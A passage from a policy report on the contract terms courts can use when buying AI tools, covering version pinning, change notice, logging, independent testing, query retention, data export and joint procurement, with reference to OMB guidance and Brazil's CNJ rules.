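Many of the protections depend on the court's contract, whichever design it chooses. The table lists six contract terms and the best existing source for each.

| Term | What it allows | Existing source |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed versions | The court keeps a tested version or returns to it | OMB encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards first, or that the vendor restore the old one |
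| Notice of changes | Staff can test an update before judges use it | OMB asks agencies to consider requiring notice of new AI features |
| Logs | The court can find every ruling that a faulty version affected | CNJ requires courts to record automatically when AI helped write a ruling |
| Testing rights | The court can run its own tests without showing the vendor the questions | OMB requires regular testing, for example every quarter, with data the vendor cannot see |
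| No retention of queries | The supplier cannot study what judges asked | Ho and Martin call for zero retention, and Stanford's agreement bars training on uploaded files |
| Exit and data export | The court can move its work to another supplier | OMB requires terms on moving data and models |

The court can meet the terms on both logs and retention by keeping the records itself and requiring the supplier to delete its copies. Brazil also keeps records within the court. Judges there may choose whether to disclose their use of AI in a ruling, but the court's internal system must record it.

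A promise of a fixed version has limits, because a developer may stop offering a model while customers still want it, as OpenAI did when it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The contract can require several months' notice and a period in which the old and new versions both run, so that the court can compare them on the same files. A court can keep a version indefinitely only by storing an open-weight model.

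Courts usually contract with a vendor that does not own the model. *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (Federal News Network, 2025) quotes a warning to agencies that product information and fixes then depend on whether the developer is willing to cooperate through the reseller. A vendor can promise a court notice of every change only if OpenAI, Google or Anthropic has promised to notify the vendor. The court should therefore ask to see the developer's commitment, or at least require the vendor to obtain one.

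Each additional model also adds oversight work. A court that tested three models every quarter would run 12 evaluations a year, plus more whenever a developer released an update. Small courts could not do this alone, but they could share test questions and results. OMB helps agencies do this by forbidding contracts that would stop them from disclosing test results within the government.

Buying together would also help courts bargain. Ho and Martin recommend that the federal judiciary negotiate as one customer, though they note that even then it might spend less than a medium-sized company with its own engineers. But a joint purchase could select a single supplier and put every court on the same model. A framework contract could avoid this by setting the same terms for several suppliers and letting each court choose. A discount for buying in bulk from one supplier would still give courts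 a reason to choose the same one, and OMB suggests that agencies favour vendors that do not use such discounts.
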